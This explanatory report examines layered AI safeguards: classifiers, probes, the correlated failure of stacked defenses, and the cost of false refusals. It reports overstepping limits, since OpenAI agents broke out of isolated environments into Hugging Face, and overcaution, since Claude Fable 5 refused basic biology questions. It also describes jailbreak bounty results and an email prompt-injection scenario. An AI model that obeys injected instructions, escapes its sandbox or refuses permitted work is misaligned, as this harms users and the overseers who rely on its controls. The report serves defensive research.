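Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then judges each new part of the answer together with the prompt. A harmful request scattered across a prompt often becomes recognizable once the model starts to assemble the pieces, and a disguised answer is easier to interpret alongside the request that set up the disguise. Anthropic didn't need to train a new kind of classifier, because its existing input classifier also worked well when it read the answer. But this classifier was larger than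 the old output classifier, and using it for the whole exchange cost about 50% more than running separate input and output classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer is usable if it has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. People found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the paired classifiers (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand).

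Four of the 13 attacks on the paired classifiers got the model to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. The earlier exercise had left open whether the original design had universal jailbreaks at a refusal rate customers would accept. These results largely settle that it did, and that skilled people could find one in less than a working week. Attackers found one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took them 100 hours.

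### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. A cascade runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the first check uses some extra computation but does not itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging.

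In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap check was a language model that cost about a third as much as the stronger classifier, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the stronger classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs roughly

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cheap check accounts for 77% of that, so making it cheaper was the obvious way to save more.

A linear probe costs almost nothing, because it uses activations that the protected model has already computed. If ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe calculates

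z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A large positive z_t means that the exchange looks harmful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

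One odd activation can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged z_t over 16 tokens in training. They also changed how much each token counts. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training demands the correct final label at every token, it pulls the score for the shared paragraph toward "half likely to be harmful," even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the token at position t the weight

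exp(z̄_t / τ) / the sum of exp(z̄_s / τ) over all positions s

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. The probe can now rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, since a low score gets little weight. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, which is appropriate because in use one such alarm would cut the answer off.

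On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did nearly as well as the stronger classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with a separate classifier's worked better than using either alone. The probe and a separate classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so combining them could catch some attacks that one of them missed.

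Anthropic's production version, which it tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the probe watch every exchange. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software then combines the scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four designs. The cost column counts only the classifiers, with the paired classifiers set at 100.

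| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's main figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the paired classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system would add a little under 1% to the compute needed for an answer. This is only a rough estimate because the models have changed so much.

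Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points in the earlier paper, but their own version of the paired classifiers refused only 0.073% of queries. The improvement over that version is modest, and the exchange classifier refused slightly less than the new system. The 0.05% rate, about one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. It counts everything the system would have blocked, so some of those refusals would presumably have been correct.

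The vulnerability rate is the least certain number in the table. For the production version, it is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the paired classifiers' rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for a lower rate is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the paired classifiers' rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the exercises, so small differences between the rows mean little.

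Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions for either the production version or the cascade with the small classifier. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reward program is good for comparing designs, but it doesn't show what the best attackers can do.

### OpenAI's filters, and who does the refusing

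OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite its description of a fast classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute and runs on the content that is. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of a harmful exchange from the start.

Topics are easier to recognize than intentions, so OpenAI's first check should be easier to build and harder to fool with an innocent tone. But it also sends biology students' homework questions to the second stage, and a request that hides its topic could avoid that stage. FAR.AI tested both companies' products with fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak in either, so these results don't show which design is better.

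The filters are only part of what OpenAI runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for all developers' safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defenses that some developers already run in production. If that is right, the companies whose models were cheap to break could improve a lot without inventing new defenses.

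A customer usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, which complicates public rankings. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Models earn credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, but refusals count more. The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context.

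Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which reflects how an attacker would access each kind of model. A closed model's refusals can therefore come from its weights or from the service around them, while an open-weight model's refusals can come only from its weights. This means a gap between the two groups doesn't show that one developer trained its model better.

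*RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 leading models, also suggests that the service can account for most refusals. On identical prompts about biological research, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's programming interface, though the uncertainty is large (from about 6 to 78 times, after allowing for similarities between answers from the same model). Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, and the paper attributes the effect to how researchers accessed the models more than to the weights. The shared code is indirect evidence, but it fits what Saebo and colleagues found in cybersecurity.

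A company that accesses a closed model through a different route from the one tested, with different filters, shouldn't assume that the published refusal rate applies to its product.

### When the attacker writes what the model reads

These filters mainly detect users who want forbidden help. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest. Suppose an employee asks the pharmacy's assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send the refill list to an outside address. The account check passes because the employee did log in, the employee's request is harmless, and a weapons classifier would not flag a refill list.

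The attack works because the employee's instructions and the attacker's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give some parts more authority, but nothing in the network guarantees that the model will apply that distinction every time. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has to read the email to summarize it, and anything it reads can influence what it does next.

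Training and filters have made these attacks harder. With safeguards on, Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, those figures would mean success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. That is a large improvement between models released a few months apart. But an assistant that reads thousands of messages a week gives attackers many chances, and they can easily send another email.

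The pharmacy should therefore plan for the day when an injection works. A simple way to think about the expected damage from one attempt is

q × c × D

where q is the chance that the injection fools the model, c is the chance that the resulting action gets past any confirmation step, and D is the damage the action can do. Better training lowers q. Limited permissions lower D, and they do so however clever the injection is. With the login check, a successful attack on a customer's chat exposes one record instead of the whole database, and with a list of approved recipients the attacker can't receive even that one.

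The developer can also split the work between two components, one that reads incoming email without access to refill records and one that changes refills without reading email from strangers. If the two must communicate, ordinary software can restrict what passes between them to something like a product code from a fixed list, which leaves little room for an instruction. This separation makes the assistant less flexible, which is a drawback because much of an agent's appeal is that it can read anything and then act on it.

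Human confirmation lowers c. Before the refill list leaves the company, the software shows the employee the recipient and the attachment and waits for approval. The software should take these details from the tool request, since a model that has followed an attacker's instructions might also describe the action misleadingly. Confirmation works best for actions that are rare, serious and easy to recognize as wrong. Someone who approves fifty routine steps a day will soon stop reading them, and c will rise back toward 1.

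Neither measure helps much when the harm is in the assistant's answer. If a pharmacy's assistant recommends one brand because of a supplier's leaflet, it takes no action that needs approval. The pharmacy would have to notice from its logs that the recommendations had changed, or limit which documents the assistant reads.

Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be working in isolated environments, without an outside attacker misleading them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The company has since tightened its restrictions on internet access and now monitors all internal use of its models with tools.

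## Do several safeguards add up, or do they fail together?

Developers often respond to a failed control by adding layers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. They hope each layer will catch some of what the others miss. Multiplying two filters' miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past both only if the filters' mistakes are unrelated. In that case, a filter that misses 20% of attacks and another that misses 10% would together miss 2%.

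### The chance of passing two safeguards

Pick one of an attacker's inputs at random. Let B₁ equal 1 if the first safeguard lets it through and 0 if it doesn't, and define B₂ the same way for the second safeguard. The averages of B₁ and B₂ are the failure rates, p₁ and p₂. The product B₁B₂ equals 1 only when both safeguards fail, so the chance that both fail is the average of that product:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of B₁ and B₂

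The covariance is the correlation, r, times the two standard deviations. Something that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one filter misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, then 2% of attacks get past both when the failures are uncorrelated. When the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 8%.

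The second layer still helps, but how much depends on which filter the developer already has. Adding the better filter to the weaker one cuts the failure rate from 20% to 8%, while adding the weaker filter to the better one cuts it only from 10% to 8%. This is because the weaker filter stops 80% of all attacks but only a fifth of those that get past the better one. In this example, the correlation between the filters' failures can't exceed about 0.67. At that level, every attack that gets past the better filter also gets past the weaker one, so adding the weaker filter doesn't reduce the failure rate.

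Safeguards can fail together even if they share no flaw. Suppose two filters catch all of the easier half of attacks, but independently miss 40% and 20% of the harder half. Their overall failure rates are 20% and 10%, but 4% of attacks get past both, twice the 2% you get by multiplying those rates. A developer might look for a shared bug when the filters fail together only because the same attacks are hard for both.

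### What combinations achieve in tests

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defenses, many of them in combination. The table shows how much some of the guard models and filters reduced attack success on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The last column shows the reduction that multiplying the separate results would predict.

| Combination | Reduction, each alone | Reduction, together | Multiplication predicts |
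|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, on inputs | 54.0%, 79.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, on outputs | 67.0%, 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Four guard models, on outputs | 15.8% to 70.8% | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| PromptGuard and a perplexity filter, on inputs | 54.0%, 19.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% |

The second guard always helped, but in the first three rows it helped less than multiplication predicts. Four output guards left 12.4% of the original attack success, whereas multiplication predicts 2.7%. Going from two output guards to four gained only about four percentage points.

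The last combination did better than multiplying the individual figures would predict. The two safeguards probably catch different attacks, because a perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is, while PromptGuard is a small classifier trained to recognize attacks. The comparison is rough because each figure averages over five kinds of attack, and a request counted as jailbroken if any of several attempts worked.

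Luo and Han also tested their recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A pair of input guards cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%, respectively. A longer combination, with an input guard, a safety reminder and an output guard, cut it by 100% and 96.3%. They had chosen attacks that worked on unguarded models, so attacks aimed at the guards could do better. They did not test the strongest closed models, partly because those models resisted nearly all the attacks in early trials, which left little for a guard to improve.

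### Three questions that sound alike

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that people tend to confuse when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Shared vulnerability to a type of request.** The attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Shared failure on one input.** Both safeguards see the same prompt. Do both let it through? The formula above describes this case.
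- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker works on the whole product. How often do they get the forbidden help?

Suppose one filter blocks text that looks garbled and another blocks text that mentions weapons. An attacker might get a fluent request past the first and a garbled version of the same request past the second. Both filters can be beaten, but each would have blocked the prompt that beat the other, so neither prompt gets past both. The attacker might still find one that does. Safeguards can also behave differently together than they do alone, because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes what later layers read.

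Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards. The stack contained a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes that read different layers of the network, a filter for improbable text and another for odd tokens. It also had a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that sent several altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority of the answers. They tested the stack on Vicuna-7B, then on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which refuses more readily. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried 100 harmful requests in each of three independent runs.

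The attack succeeded 74% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguards. The guard model cut this to 3%, the voting method cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

### Correlated failures with no safeguards present

The measure of shared vulnerability does not by itself show that the safeguards share a weakness. For pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also repeated the attack on the model without any safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62.

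The most strongly correlated pair exceeded that baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by as much as 0.094. The researchers therefore couldn't distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards from the correlation between two runs of the same attack on a model with none. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. After the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unguarded model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

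The safeguards still clearly tended to fail on the same requests, which would be a problem for a developer whatever the cause. Given the baseline, though, these correlations aren't evidence that two particular mechanisms share a blind spot.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard, the filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of 1, the highest possible, and neither had blocked any prompts. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to at least 770 of the 800 prompts, so on these inputs they were nearly the same as no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unguarded model on the same prompts, which makes an inactive safeguard easy to spot.

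### The assembled stack

The table compares how often the attack got through the assembled stack with two figures from separate tests. The "predicted" column gives the share of requests that got past every layer when the attacker faced the layers one at a time.

| Stack | Best layer alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
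| Vicuna, without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 2, without the guard model | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded to compare prediction with measurement. Without it, both stacks were weaker than predicted, even though the prediction accounted for some requests being easier than others. Six layers still worked better than the best single layer for Vicuna, but not for Llama 2.

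Multiplying the six separate attack success rates for Vicuna gives about 14%, but the measured rate was 57.3%. The gap exists partly because the safeguards tend to fail together, and partly because each attack success rate also depends on the model's own refusals, so multiplying six of them counts those refusals six times.

The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried another automated attacker, a language model that reworded requests after reading the replies. It got past the guard model 19% of the time and succeeded 22% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguards. The 22% was low because this attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The two rates come from separate searches, so the comparison isn't exact, but the guard seems to have made little difference to this attack. Someone who had tested only the first attack would have credited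 the guard with nearly all of the stack's protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues, which found that attackers can defeat a safeguard pipeline stage by stage.

### Why the numbers don't transfer to frontier products

Both models are small and date from 2023, and the tests covered only single messages. The stack had no account monitoring, and the attacker could test prompts against the filters and probes without risking an account, which someone attacking a closed product can't do. This may help explain why one probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 optimized ones.

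How well a safeguard works also depends on the model it protects. The voting method was tested on the same prompts that had been used to attack the unguarded model. It cut their success rate from 76% to 54% for Vicuna, but for Llama 2 the rate was 15% without voting and 17% with it.

Repeating the study on a leading product might not produce a usable correlation, because the method needs safeguards that fail fairly often. The attack rarely succeeded on Llama 2, and the three estimates of the baseline correlation for that model ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody can calculate the correlation between two layers' failures from a test in which neither fails.

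Anthropic's combination of a probe and a small classifier provides some evidence from larger models. On the company's recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that it outperformed a pair of separate classifiers that took more compute to run. This suggests that reading activations adds information that a second reading of the text doesn't, even when the training data come from the same source. But the researchers chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they scored it on, and recorded attacks can't show how attackers would adapt to a new defense.

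### Rules and judges

If safeguards fail together because they use the same evidence in similar ways, adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another copy of the same one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on five layers of checks that approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. One layer compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, and the other four used language models to judge whether to allow it. The test used 1,119 actions, such as commands and file changes, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

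The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Those rates imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' errors.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

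n = log P(all fail) / log g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate failure rates. For the two judges, log 0.052 / log 0.105 is about 1.3. Under a strict count of misses, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with judges from other companies, the pairs were still worth only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. This fits research on model judges in other fields. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their errors with labels from 100 people per item. With k judges and an average correlation r̄ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

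k / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Using judges from different developers therefore gives some independence, but much less than you would expect from the number of companies. The exact numbers don't apply to safeguards, because neither task involved attackers and a majority vote differs from a stack in which any layer can block.

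Yang's result for rules and judges is encouraging but narrow. All the actions came from the project that built the rule layer, and the project had patched some rules after seeing cases they missed. Nobody adapted an attack to the checks, and someone who knew the rules' patterns could write an action that matches none of them. A formal test also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent. On another team's set of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap in misses between the rules and each judge was about midway between the level expected from independence and the maximum possible.

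A layer can also fail independently of its partner and still be weak. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions involving cloud services and other areas that its rules didn't cover. If its failures are independent, a layer that weak lets through about half of the dangerous actions its partner misses.

The miss rate also depends on how requests for human review are counted. One judge returned "review," a request for a person to decide, on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A company that has nobody to answer those requests should use the higher figure.

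### When layers interfere

The formula treats safeguards as separate checks on an unchanged input, but real safeguards can rewrite, delete or mark text before passing it on. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations of up to four layers of defense against indirect prompt injection.

Against a fixed set of attacks, one pair of defenses cut the attack success rate from 13.3% to 0.4%, and a combination of four cut it to zero. But with all four in place, the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. An agent this impaired would also struggle to follow an attacker's instructions, so the zero is a poor measure of protection. When the researchers designed attacks specifically for each combination, the pair and the four each let through 8%.

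The researchers traced 30 of the larger stack's 38 failed tasks to interactions between layers. In one case, a defense that marked outside text by adding characters to it also marked a file's ID number, so the file tool couldn't find the file. Recording where each piece of text came from raised the share of completed tasks from 5% to 35%, and attack success on the fixed set stayed at zero.

Interference can also disable part of a product completely. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), wrapping four defenses around an agent's memory cut off access for the component that ranked search results, which then failed on every question. The crash revealed the problem, but the paper warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

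Layers can also complement each other by guarding different routes. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined four defenses for groups of cooperating agents. Signatures protected messages between agents, a filter cleaned text from tools, permissions limited what each agent could do, and a monitor looked for unusual behavior. Together they cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. Multiplying the defenses' average failure rates makes little sense here, because a defense can work well on one route and not at all on another. For example, a signature on a message between agents does nothing about a poisoned search result, so its failure rate on that route is 100%.

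### Choosing the next layer

Suppose the pharmacy already screens customers' messages with a classifier and wants to add another safeguard. A second classifier for the same messages is probably the easiest to buy, but it will tend to miss the same disguised requests. A login check, a recipient list and account monitoring all use information that one disguised message can't change, so they are less likely to fail when the classifier does.

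The pharmacy should choose the candidate that catches the most of the current stack's misses. Yang measured this for all four possible groups of three judges. Across those groups, adding the rule layer caught 86 misses, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. Yang also added cloud-security rules, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but didn't improve the combined system, because they caught nothing that the three-judge stacks had missed.

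Testing layers separately is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and would have exposed the four inactive safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. The pharmacy then needs to test the assembled product against more than one kind of attack, and on ordinary tasks to check that it still works. Switching off one layer at a time during these tests shows what each contributes.

If the pharmacy knows only that one filter misses 20% of a set of attacks and the other misses 10% of the same set, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The pharmacy should plan for 10% until it tests the filters together. Even that could be too low if the filters interfere with each other or an attacker adapts to the pair.

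## What do the extra layers cost legitimate users and developers?

Any filter that stops attacks also stops some legitimate requests, which are far more common. Take a hypothetical service that receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers would have refused. Each day the filter flags 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so about one in 500 flagged requests is malicious.

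This service gets a million harmless requests for each malicious one, so a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 means about 500 false alarms per malicious request. The rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the service's flags to be correct.

How much this matters depends on what the software does with a flagged request. If it only blocks the request, the filter is worth having when an answered attack does more than about 500 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That is easily true of help with a nerve agent, but not of a rude limerick.

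Having people review every flag would be very expensive. At two minutes each, 50,000 flags take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. If a second classifier screened the flagged requests first, keeping 95% of the malicious ones and clearing 99% of the others, 90 malicious requests and 500 harmless ones would remain, which three people could review in a day. But the second classifier would have to be that accurate on requests the first one had already misclassified, and two classifiers often make errors on the same wording.

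Account bans need much better evidence than a single flag. If the service banned people at their first flag, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. Suppose it waits for three flags in a month, and each honest user sends 20 requests a day. If errors were independent, about 0.4% of honest users, or some 18,000 of the service's 5 million users, would still reach three flags. But errors are concentrated among people whose work sounds dangerous. Someone like that might trigger the filter on 1% of requests instead of 0.05%, and would then have a 94% chance of a ban within the month.

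### When every layer can refuse

Adding layers usually increases false refusals, sometimes by more than separate tests of each layer would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven-layer stack on 100 harmless prompts, each written to resemble a harmful one. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no safeguards. When the layers were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no layer had refused by itself.

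The 60% refusal rate might have been higher if the layers had not often refused the same prompts. Independent refusals would have given 81%, or roughly 68% if the model's own refusals are counted once instead of seven times. But combining the layers added more refusals than this overlap prevented. Two layers, the system prompt and the voting method, change what the model reads, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

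On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. With Llama 2 as the protected model, the false refusal rate reached 100%, so blocking every attack on that model doesn't show that the stack can tell attacks from harmless prompts. Much of this burden on users also came with little added protection, since five of the seven layers had made no clear difference to the main attack on Vicuna.

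Production systems refuse far less, partly because few real customers write prompts that sound like attacks. The layers also combine differently, since any layer in the test stack could refuse a prompt but the first check in Anthropic's cascade can't. The researchers had set each adjustable filter to block 1% of ordinary instructions, about 20 times the share that Anthropic's whole cascade would have refused. Anthropic's low rate came from classifiers with a narrow policy on weapons. A broader policy blocks more legitimate users even if the classifier follows it perfectly.

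### Biologists and security professionals

Anthropic chose a much broader policy for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers redirected most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, along with flagged cybersecurity requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average is a poor guide to how often a biologist would be redirected.

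The Verge, a technology news site, asked Claude Fable 5 some basic biology questions at launch. The model refused questions on subjects including cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever and how asthma drugs work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of these questions in full. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

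Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier on a more detailed policy, which cut redirections of biology-related requests to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

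After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to the same report, less capable models could find the same flaws, so the classifier inconvenienced ordinary programmers while withholding little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

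The next release relaxed the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because the model could now look for software vulnerabilities. The release still redirected requests for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems), writing exploits and finding flaws in compiled programs, which are a large part of many security professionals' work. Saebo and colleagues had also found that most closed models, across companies, refused a large share of safe security requests.

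The founder of a company that routes requests among models said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A routing company profits when customers split their requests among models, so this is weak evidence of how many left, but Hugging Face's switch to open-weight models during its own emergency shows that the problem exists.

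The 85% and 60% figures are relative, so neither shows how often a working biologist or security tester still gets a false refusal. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside their safeguards' performance in each category of biological risk. Outsiders could then see whether a company had made its filter more accurate or only more permissive.

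### Narrower rules, partial answers and weaker models

Rewriting the policy helps the most people when the filter is blocking school textbook questions. But some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Narrowing the policy can shrink that margin. The company says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate to compare with the 85%.

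Partial answers, like those OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give, are less useful to a virologist who needs the missing detail than to a student who wants to know how a virus spreads.

Routing is a compromise between refusing and answering. When one of Fable 5's classifiers triggers, the software passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. A mistaken refusal costs an honest user the whole answer, worth b, while mistaken routing costs only the difference between the two answers:

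cost of a mistaken flag = b(strong model) − b(weaker model)

Redirection makes almost no difference for a question about mitochondria, but it can make a large difference for research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5, which by then handled the redirected biology requests, scored 29.0%. Fable 5 had scored 24.7%, so scientists probably lost more by being redirected to Opus 5 once Fable 5.1 arrived. The comparison is imperfect because, according to Anthropic, the safeguards probably lowered the Fable models' benchmark results.

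An attacker whom the classifier catches also gets the weaker model, so routing is only as safe as that model and its own safeguards. Routing can also disrupt agents' work. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well models operate a computer, the Fable models scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. False alarms are also more likely during long jobs. If each step has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

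### Verified access

A biologist who needs the strong model's full answer has to give the developer a reason to trust them. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. If vetting keeps out most attackers, the developer can loosen the filter for members and still let very few attacks through.

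One objection to such programs is that they favor people with a well-known employer and the right nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organizations could use it. A freelance security tester in Nairobi may have to use a weaker model than an approved company in Virginia doing the same work, while the attackers on both networks use whatever they like. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to include more domestic and foreign partners. It also uses Mythos 5.1 in a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review, which gives customers some of the model's benefit without direct access.

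Checking users' identities is difficult. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable until July 1.

Attackers also have a reason to steal vetted accounts. The GovAI report recommends that developers who relax a model's restrictions for vetted researchers compensate with other oversight. This usually means monitoring the account, which raises a second objection.

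### Who keeps the logs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic on models of that class be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Many businesses had chosen Anthropic's services on the condition that it kept nothing. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A hospital or law firm still has good reason to worry about another company storing its patients' or clients' secrets.

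Keeping logs helps detect attacks that only become visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. Logs can also help honest users, because developers need examples of mistaken flags to fix them.

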